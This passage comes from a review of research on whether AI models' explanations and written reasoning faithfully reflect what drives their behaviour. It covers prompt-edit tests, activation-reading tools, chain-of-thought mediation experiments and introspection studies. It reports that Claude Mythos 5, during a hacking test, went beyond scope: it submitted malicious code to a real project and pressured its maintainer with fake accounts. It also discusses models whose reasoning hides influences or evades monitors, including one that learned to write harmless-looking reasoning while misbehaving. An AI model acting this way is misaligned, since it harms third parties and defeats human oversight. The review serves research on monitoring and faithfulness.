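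An explanation written from this investigation also includes the claim that Gemma relied on the names rather than tracing the arithmetic. The experiments don't test whether Gemma traced the arithmetic, because they would have come out the same way if it had worked out the correct range internally and a stronger signal from the word "max" had then overridden it. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher would have to check whether the activations contain the correct range and intervene on it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore define their explanations as claims about behaviour, not about internal computation.

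All tests that only edit the prompt, including hint tests, concept edits and NSG, measure behavioural faithfulness. An explanation that is wrong about the model's internals, such as Claude's claim to have carried the 1, can therefore pass them if it leads to the right predictions.

### Three tools that gave no advantage

Karvonen and colleagues used their experiments to test whether tools that read activations help an observer predict behaviour. From each investigation they took up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were plausible because the investigating agent had thought them worth testing.

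A predictor then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools up to five times: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The scores below are for claims about Gemma-3-27B. Each score is the chance that the predictor ranked a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

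| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, nor did an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

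The predictors did consider the tools. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", although the user had not named a channel. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default value of a parameter in an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. With only the conversation, the predictor leaned towards the right answer. After reading the natural language autoencoder's description of the activations, which referred to famous streamers, it concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that the default value didn't matter.

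As in this example, the tools usually described the edited feature and the behaviour but not the connection between them, which may explain the failure more generally. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims examined. With this tool, the predictor also predicted no effect more often, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%.

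The same kinds of tool have helped in experiments with deliberately altered models, such as the benchmark on which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves obvious traces in such models. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, a tool may detect that word even when it isn't in the prompt. By contrast, the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor already has.

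Karvonen and colleagues list several limits on this negative result:

- All three tools read activations, and the connection between a feature and a behaviour may be visible only in the weights or circuits.
- The tools could not intervene, because an intervention would have amounted to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to guess. The result therefore says nothing against steering or activation patching.
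- Nobody knows the best possible score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt.
- The test includes only behaviour that a clean edit to the prompt can explain. Tools are most valuable where no such edit exists, for instance when investigators suspect that a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

The last point would also have limited what a good result could show. Still, if a tool cannot help with causes that researchers can check, there is little reason to trust it on causes they can't check.

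### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Tests that compare a model's explanations with its behaviour can also be used to train the model. In Hase and Potts's method, a model answers a question once with a hint and once without it. A simulator model reads the reasoning from the first run and predicts the answer in the second. If the prediction is wrong, the tested model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence plainly, making up to ten attempts until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the original reasoning less likely. The model may still follow hints after this training, but it is trained to say so in its reasoning when it does.

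In one example, a user asked whether it was morally unacceptable to eat the last donut, which their husband had been saving, and said they thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted this opinion but justified its "no" by calling the act minor. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes", but would adjust its answer to match the user's view.

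The main reported gain with hints was 35 points. The G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets, and on the sentence questions the monitor caught 87% of influential hints, up from 12%. Instructing a model to explain itself faithfully worked much less well than training. For the largest Qwen3 model, training beat the best prompt by 25 points.

For general questions, Hase and Potts replaced the hints with related questions written by another model, for instance with "most" changed to "least". The gain was only about 2 points, though it is not directly comparable to the gain with hints, which was measured in G-mean rather than simulator accuracy. The gain also did not always come from better reasoning. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the model's answers improved as well, which means the model had become more consistent and so easier to predict.

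The training also failed to carry over between hints and general questions. It did little to improve reasoning about the influence of hints against an option, such as a comment in the prompt that marked an option as incorrect. The G-mean rose from 53% to 57% for these hints, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option.

Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts, to train two models with about 8 billion parameters each. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an inserted word or user opinion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and it reached 0.69 on a dataset the models had not trained on. Training on inserted words helped only a little with user opinions, and vice versa. In a separate experiment, the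 researchers trained models only to predict which insertions would change their answers. The models became much better at this, but their explanations still left out the influences they could now identify.

Training on more varied behaviour seems to generalise better. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on tens of thousands of CHIVE claims to answer whether a given edit would change their behaviour. They tested the models on hints, which the training had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that the user's opinion had mattered. Afterwards, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. It also improved on simulated conversations from a tool that looks for unsafe behaviour.

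However, a user who asks why a model did something wants an explanation rather than a yes-or-no answer about a prompt edit they had to think of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations. These helped weak simulators predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

If training has rewarded explanations for helping a simulator, a high score with that simulator is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. New kinds of edit are a better check, and improvements on these have often been the smallest. Even success on new edits would not test the internal computation. For example, the trained model wrote that it would have called the donut-eater's act unacceptable without the hint. That prediction is correct, but it doesn't establish that the network first reached that judgment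 and then set it aside.

### Replaying a security incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked people outside the test. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the task in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

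During the attack, Mythos 5 called these people "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. Investigators can therefore test whether it attacked because it took the maintainer for a simulation. If so, good evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with edits. During a long task, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, and the model then continues from it. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating the results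 of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same edited summary and asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

The edits changed what Mythos 5 said about attacking, but not whether it attacked. With about four edits, it said more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. Even after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

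Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between their answers and their behavior depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. Opus 5.5, the one model that never attacked, may have behaved well partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

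Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although a human who uses such assistants would have one too. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

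The model's stated belief that the maintainer was a simulation may have caused the attack, and pursuing the task may have kept the model from revising that belief when evidence contradicted it. Or the model may have been going to attack anyway and mentioned simulation only to justify it. Some attacks came without any such justification. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

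The replays cannot show which account is right. Mythos 5 sometimes kept calling the maintainer simulated during the attack, even after the edits had made it clear that the maintainer was real, so the experiment did not reliably change the belief that was supposed to explain the attack. Its answers to direct questions may not reveal what it relied on while working. The replays also took place in a simulation, so a model that concluded it was in one would have been right, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to find the activations that represent the maintainer as real or simulated during the attack, change them, and see whether the attack stops.

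## Whether written reasoning causes the answer

The chain of thought a model writes before answering may help cause the answer, or it may only accompany an answer the network had already determined. Unlike an activation, the reasoning is in plain language, so a researcher can test its role by editing it and letting the model continue.

### Three possible structures

The written reasoning $R$ is a mediator if the question $Q$ affects the answer $A$ through it. Two experiments, one that replaces $R$ and one that replaces $Q$, can distinguish the possible causal structures.

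| Role of the reasoning | Paths | New reasoning, same question | New question, same reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mediator | Q → R → A | Answer follows the reasoning | Answer stays the same |
| Partial mediator | Q → R → A and Q → A | Answer may change | Answer may change |
| By-product | Q → A and Q → R | Answer stays the same | Answer follows the question |

Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24 and writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68". A researcher changes 68 to 78. The model will answer 418 if the text is a full mediator and 408 if it is a by-product. The researcher then restores the original text and changes the question to 17 × 25. Now the model will answer 408 if the text is a full mediator and 425 if it is a by-product.

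Researchers can deliberately train a model to write reasoning that doesn't cause its answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training a model on prompts that contain the correct answer and a request for plausible reasoning. One question asks how many swaps would make the string 10001111001110 alternate between 0 and 1. The prompt gives the answer as −1, meaning that no number of swaps would work. The model could correctly argue that the task is impossible because the string has eight ones and only six zeros, but it would not have found the answer that way.

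Without such control over the prompt, the structure is harder to establish. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* interprets the 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues as a rejection of the full-mediator structure, because a bias in the prompt changed the answers without appearing in the reasoning. But the models did change their reasoning, selecting evidence that favoured the biased answer. The bias could therefore have affected the answer entirely through the reasoning, without being mentioned there. To show that the bias affected the answer in some other way, a researcher has to hold the reasoning text fixed.

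### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced several tests that later researchers have built on. They gave eight multiple-choice tasks to an assistant with 175 billion parameters and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences. They then intervened in four ways:

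1. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer, the remaining sentences made no difference.
2. They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the tested model continue from there.
3. They had another model, which could not see the question, paraphrase the opening sentences. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried hidden information.
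4. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. If accuracy is still higher than with no reasoning, the benefit comes from extra computation and not from what the model wrote.

Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, and replacing it with dots did not improve accuracy over answering with no reasoning. One algebra question shows how a mistake in the reasoning can change the answer. In a fictional population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly answered that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

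For the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same and used the area above the curve as the score. A score of 0.44 means, roughly, that 44% of answers differed from the original, averaged over the points where they intervened.

| Task | Score for cuts | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
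| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning often determined the answer on algebra questions but hardly ever on easy science questions. On the logic questions, it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so reasoning can influence answers without making them much more accurate. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model's answers changed after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's did, probably because the larger model could more often reach the right answer without reasoning.

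These tests can mislead in both directions. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading finished reasoning mostly copies the answer stated in it, such as a closing "the answer is X". If so, editing that line could change the model's answer even if the earlier steps have no effect on it. Lanham and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their mistake test, because the model wrote everything after the mistake, including the closing line.

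A model can also recover what a researcher removes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut 73 pieces of reasoning just before the model settled on its answer. This had no significant effect, apparently because the model could work out the answer again from the remaining text. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts a step and deletes everything after it, so later sentences cannot correct the error.

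### Resampling from a sentence

Asking for an immediate answer works badly with long reasoning, where an early sentence may matter because of what it leads the model to write later. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish its reasoning. To measure the importance of a sentence $S_i$, they

1. kept the text up to and including $S_i$ and generated 100 continuations, each with a final answer;
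2. kept only the text before $S_i$ and generated another 100, so that the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place;
3. discarded the continuations in which $T_i$ meant much the same as $S_i$;
4. compared the two distributions of final answers.

In symbols,

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the answer with the original sentence and $A'$ the answer with a different one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

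Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten hard maths problems, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. When they forced the model to answer immediately, calculations seemed to matter most. With resampling, the most important sentences were those where the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. Many calculations followed almost automatically once the model had chosen a plan.

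In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by reasoning that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first 6 needs only three bits (110). In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal instead, which led to 419,430 and then to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at sentence 13. The rise did not appear when the model was forced to answer immediately, because it had not yet done the conversion.

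The main analysis covers only 20 solutions from one model, though Bogdan and colleagues also applied their methods to other reasoning models. In a separate test, they blocked attention to each sentence and measured the effect on later sentences. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average). Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones.

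Resampling can also underestimate a sentence's effect on the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often restate a removed idea a few sentences later, much as backup heads replace an ablated head. The paper's solution is to resample until the idea is absent from the entire text before comparing the answers.

### Unlearning a step

Deleting "Lyon is in France" from a model's written reasoning does not delete the fact from its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the weights. They briefly trained the model to make the content words of one reasoning sentence less likely, updating only one matrix in each MLP. They then asked for the answer without any written reasoning. If unlearning any one of the sentences changed the answer, they counted the reasoning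 as faithful.

The researchers tested four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, using only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Unlearning changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on difficult science questions, unlearning changed 40% of answers, while inserting a mistake into the text changed 16%. In a few cases, inserting mistakes changed more answers than unlearning did. For a Phi-3 model on StrategyQA, inserted mistakes changed 50% and unlearning changed 22%.

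Some of these changes may be side effects. In the Llama case, unlearning a sentence also changed 1.7% of answers to other questions. With five sentences per explanation, independent side effects at this rate would affect about 8% of cases. That is well below 40%, so side effects probably don't explain most of the changes. Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness, because a model may be able to reach the same answer in another way.

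Unlearning measures something different from the other tests, because the model writes no reasoning before the answer it is tested on. If that answer changes, this suggests that the model relies on the knowledge in the unlearned sentence even when it doesn't write the sentence. Written reasoning could therefore pass this test by describing the computation accurately, even if writing it has no effect on the answer.

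### A step can matter and still mislead

A written reasoning step can influence the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it, and the reverse is also possible. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that explains why √144 is 12. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" leaves the answer unchanged, so the written step doesn't influence it. The step may still accurately describe the model's computation if the network retrieved that fact from memory.

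A reasoning step can also cause the answer while misstating the reason for it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly said no in 198 of 200 responses. In one of them, it argued correctly that the river is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, the model still said no in 126 of 200 responses, although the correct answer is yes. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

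Each argument supports its own answer, and editing either might well change that answer. But a model that applied one rule to both questions would not have accepted the first argument and then abandoned it on the second question. Something other than the stated principles seems to have affected the choice between the arguments, perhaps a general tendency to say no to questions of this form.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such contradictions in 4,834 pairs of questions. They counted a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a broader bias towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. They acknowledge that they have not established the direction of cause, because a change in wording might lead a model to recall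 different facts. However, probes could partly detect the bias in the activations before the model began to reason.

Other work also suggests that the influence of written reasoning on an answer is a poor measure of the reasoning's truth. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning was unfaithful mostly on questions where the model's initial belief was weak, and left the answer unchanged mostly where that belief was strong. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a score for how well the reasoning aligned with concepts inside Gemma-2-2B had almost no correlation with the reasoning's causal effect (0.04 on science questions and 0.12 on maths problems).

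### The case against chain of thought as explanation

Barez and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

Part of the case against treating written reasoning as the cause of the answer rests on observed failures. Models leave hints out of their written reasoning, and they also correct their own mistakes without saying so. For instance, a model may calculate a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later add "the hypotenuse length of 13". The right number must have come from something other than the written steps.

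The other part is that a transformer computes along many paths in parallel. Written reasoning presents one step after another, so it can describe at most a few of the paths that contributed to the answer. Barez and colleagues recommend checking that edits to the reasoning change the answer, but they do not consider this sufficient, because reasoning that passes the check can still leave out relevant steps.

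The architectural argument shows that written reasoning is incomplete, which is true of every useful explanation. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Much of the reasoning that failed a hint test was faithful according to other measures, including the unlearning test. For some models, the share was more than half. These measures test different things, so the disagreement does not show that the hint tests were wrong. Hint tests are still useful to a doctor who needs to know whether a model copied its diagnosis from a note in the file.

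*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that monitoring requires only that the written reasoning contain enough information to reveal dangerous behaviour. The paper compares the reasoning to a scratchpad, a tool for tasks that need planning or memory. METR's experiments suggest that the reasoning might contain enough information for monitoring.

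### When the model has to write

The most important reply to Barez and colleagues is that a model can't do some calculations without writing out intermediate steps. In a standard transformer, each layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions, but it can't send a result back down. A calculation with more successive steps than the network has layers must therefore pass through written tokens, which re-enter at the first layer. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used this kind of argument to defend monitoring, saying that a model needs almost no reasoning to follow a simple hint but might have to write its plan down if it were working out how to deceive its developers.

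*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes tasks that require written reasoning from tasks that do not. But even when a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, the reasoning may not mention everything that influenced the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this with difficult classification tasks, such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's records. They considered reasoning necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without it.

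To measure the influence of one attribute, such as the patient's sex, they removed it from the prompt and generated about 1,000 new pieces of reasoning. Let $p_1$ be the rate of correct answers with the attribute and $p_0$ the rate without it. The attribute must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If accuracy is 50% with the attribute and 40% without it, $R$ is 0.10/0.50, or 20%. Reasoning that discloses the main influences should then present the attribute as a reason in at least 20% of correct responses.

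The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never gave either as a reason. The model could not have reached these diagnoses without writing, so the reasoning was not simply a made-up justification for an answer the model already had.

Bürger and colleagues then tested whether the attributes could affect the answer without changing the written reasoning. They took reasoning that the model wrote without the attribute in the prompt and found the point where its preferred answer stopped changing. At that point, they added the attribute to the prompt while keeping the reasoning and its activations fixed. The direct effect of adding it was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore required the reasoning to change,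 even though the reasoning did not mention that influence.

This is strong evidence against the simple claim that reasoning reveals its causes whenever the model needs it to reach the answer. It does not refute the narrower claim that reasoning reveals influences that themselves take many steps to work out. A patient's sex can slightly bias each step, but a plan to deceive someone may need several sentences of its own. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable when a model must devote enough consecutive steps to the thing being monitored, though they did not test this. The models they tested had at most 31 billion parameters, and the score assumes that an attribute with a sizeable effect is a main reason for the answer.

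### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

How much a model has to write also depends on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability here means how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the reasoning contains. Astra's was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths.

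Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a network passes activations through the same layers several times. This weakens the argument about layers, because each extra pass allows more successive steps before the model has to write anything. Claude Mythos 5.2 also reportedly solves more problems without verbalising its reasoning. Hard enough problems may still require such models to write out their reasoning.

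Astra can also control what it writes more easily than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 60.9% on this ability compared with 16.1%. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based mostly on tests that told the model to do so. It has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and suggests that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. That would fit the narrower claim about long computations. But the system card, as quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline on OpenAI's standard evaluations, so the problem isn't limited to cases where Astra is told to hide its reasoning.

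Training can make the reasoning less informative even when nobody intends it. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model's training reward depended partly on a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

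## Whether models have special access to their own workings

If written reasoning leaves out much of what influences an answer, researchers could instead train a model to report on its own internal states. The model might do this better than an outside observer if it has privileged access, which means it can use information about its own workings that an observer with the same data cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the idea with hunger, which people can feel in themselves but have to infer in others.

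An accurate report is not enough to show privileged access. For example, a language model can seem to correctly report its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is, but the report tracks the style of the text it has just written. After being asked for a "factual" sentence, the model generally reports a low temperature. Anyone who read the sentence could make the same guess.

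### Comparing a model with an outsider

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, developed a test that gives an outsider the same data:

1. Record how model M1 behaves on many prompts.
2. Train M1 to answer questions about this behaviour.
3. Train another model, M2, on the same questions and answers about M1.
4. Ask both models about M1's behaviour on new prompts.

If M1 predicts its own behavior better than the other model does, it probably used something that was not in the shared training data. But M1 might just be more capable, so researchers also repeat the test with the roles swapped. If each model predicts itself better than the other does, general ability cannot explain both results.

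Similarity between models might still explain these results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may have learned from different texts or may learn different patterns easily. M1 and any model that closely resembles it could then predict M1's habits more easily than other models could. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity between models largely explained their apparent advantage in predicting their own judgments about language.

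A tie means this training gave M1 no measurable advantage. M1 may lack privileged access, it may have access that the training did not teach it to use, or the shared data may have been enough for both models to do well. A tie doesn't make M1's explanations false, since an outsider's explanations can be just as accurate.

Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations, but this is weaker evidence of special access than success on this test, because the models that wrote the replacement explanations had not trained on the tested model's behaviour.

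### Predicting one's own output

Binder and colleagues asked models about simple properties of answers the models had not yet written. For example, they asked a model for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The models had to answer without written reasoning.

After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at around 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

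Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no new questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

They suggest that the models use self-simulation, in which earlier layers work out what the model would write and later layers extract the property that the question asks about. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, since a whole film review is too long to compute before writing the first token. When asked to predict the sentiment of a review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

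The self-advantage also disappeared when models predicted whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change an answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

### Training models to describe their internals

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues extended the comparison from outputs to internal states. They left the target model unchanged and trained either a copy of it or a different model as the explainer. An existing interpretability method supplied the correct answers for each of three kinds of question:

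- **What does a feature respond to?** The answers were published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, such as "city names". Researchers can score a description by giving it to another language model, called a simulator, and measuring how well it predicts where the feature is active.
- **What would patching change?** The researchers patched activations from a prompt such as "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to say whether the output would change, and to what.
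- **Which input tokens matter?** The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to an exam question, then ran the target with and without it. The explainer had to say whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

For the first two kinds of question, the explainer must take a vector from the target as input. Li and colleagues inserted the vector where the explainer would normally receive a word. Qwen3-8B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama also needed a matrix to convert the target's vectors into their own format.

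The table shows how well different explainers described activations in Llama-3.1-8B. The first score is a language model's rating of how closely the descriptions of new features matched the published ones. The second measures how well a simulator could use descriptions of whole activations, which the explainers had not trained on. Both scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | Feature descriptions | Whole activations |
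|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation matrix starts random | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation matrix trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without explanation training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

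Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned versions of a model explain it better than other models do. But on feature descriptions, the target did no better than its two closest relatives, so the advantage is shared by similar models. A better translation matrix also removed much of the larger Llama's disadvantage. On whole activations, even the untrained Llama did better than the trained Qwen. These results suggest that an explainer does well largely because the target's vectors are already in a form it can use.

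The other two kinds of question showed the same pattern. When Qwen3-8B was the target, a copy of it gave completely correct answers to 64.0% of the patching questions, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the questions about hints, the scores were 83.4% and 58.1%. Without explanation training, Qwen scored 5.0% on the patching questions and 8.9% on the hint questions.

The hint result is the study's best evidence for privileged access. The hint questions contain only text, so Llama's difficulty in reading Qwen's vectors cannot explain the gap. Self-simulation could explain it, since Qwen can compute its own answer with and without the hint.

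### Why the results differ by task

Karvonen and colleagues compared how well Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could predict their own and each other's behaviour, using data from real conversations. Each model was trained on about 24,000 claims about how prompt edits would change its own behaviour, and on equally many about the other model's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

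They are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who used almost the same pair of models. Privileged access may be fragile, as the tie on hints in the earlier study by Binder and colleagues also suggests. Alternatively, varied behaviour may require more training data, because both models have to learn how the target generally behaves before the target might benefit from information about itself.

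Response length is another possible reason. The questions about hints in Li and colleagues' study were about the most likely next token, which a model can compute internally, whereas the claims from real conversations were about features of whole replies, which it mostly cannot. This difference fits the failures on film reviews and stories, but it less clearly explains the tie on hints.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between a model's explanations and its current behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a hint, using labels that described its behaviour before training. The training changed some of its answers, so some labels became out of date. In those cases, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time, although it was never trained on that behaviour. The figure was 82% for moral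 judgments and 63% for refusals.

This happened only when a penalty during training kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better. In the model trained with the penalty, activation patches that changed its answers also tended to change its explanations in the same direction (correlation 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty).

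Guo and colleagues think this may be a stronger form of privileged access, though it doesn't compare a model with an outsider. They did check that the changed behaviour had not simply become easier for any explainer to predict. A faithful self-explanation needs the link between explanation and behaviour, whether or not an outsider could do equally well.

### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used concept injection to test whether models can notice an internal state without being trained to do so. To make a vector for "all caps", he recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the vector to the residual stream, and asked whether the model detected anything. Claude Opus 4.1 reported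 an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that their false alarm rate was about 0% on control trials without an injection, so they were not just saying yes to please the researcher. They also reported the injection before writing anything from which they could have inferred the concept.

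Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

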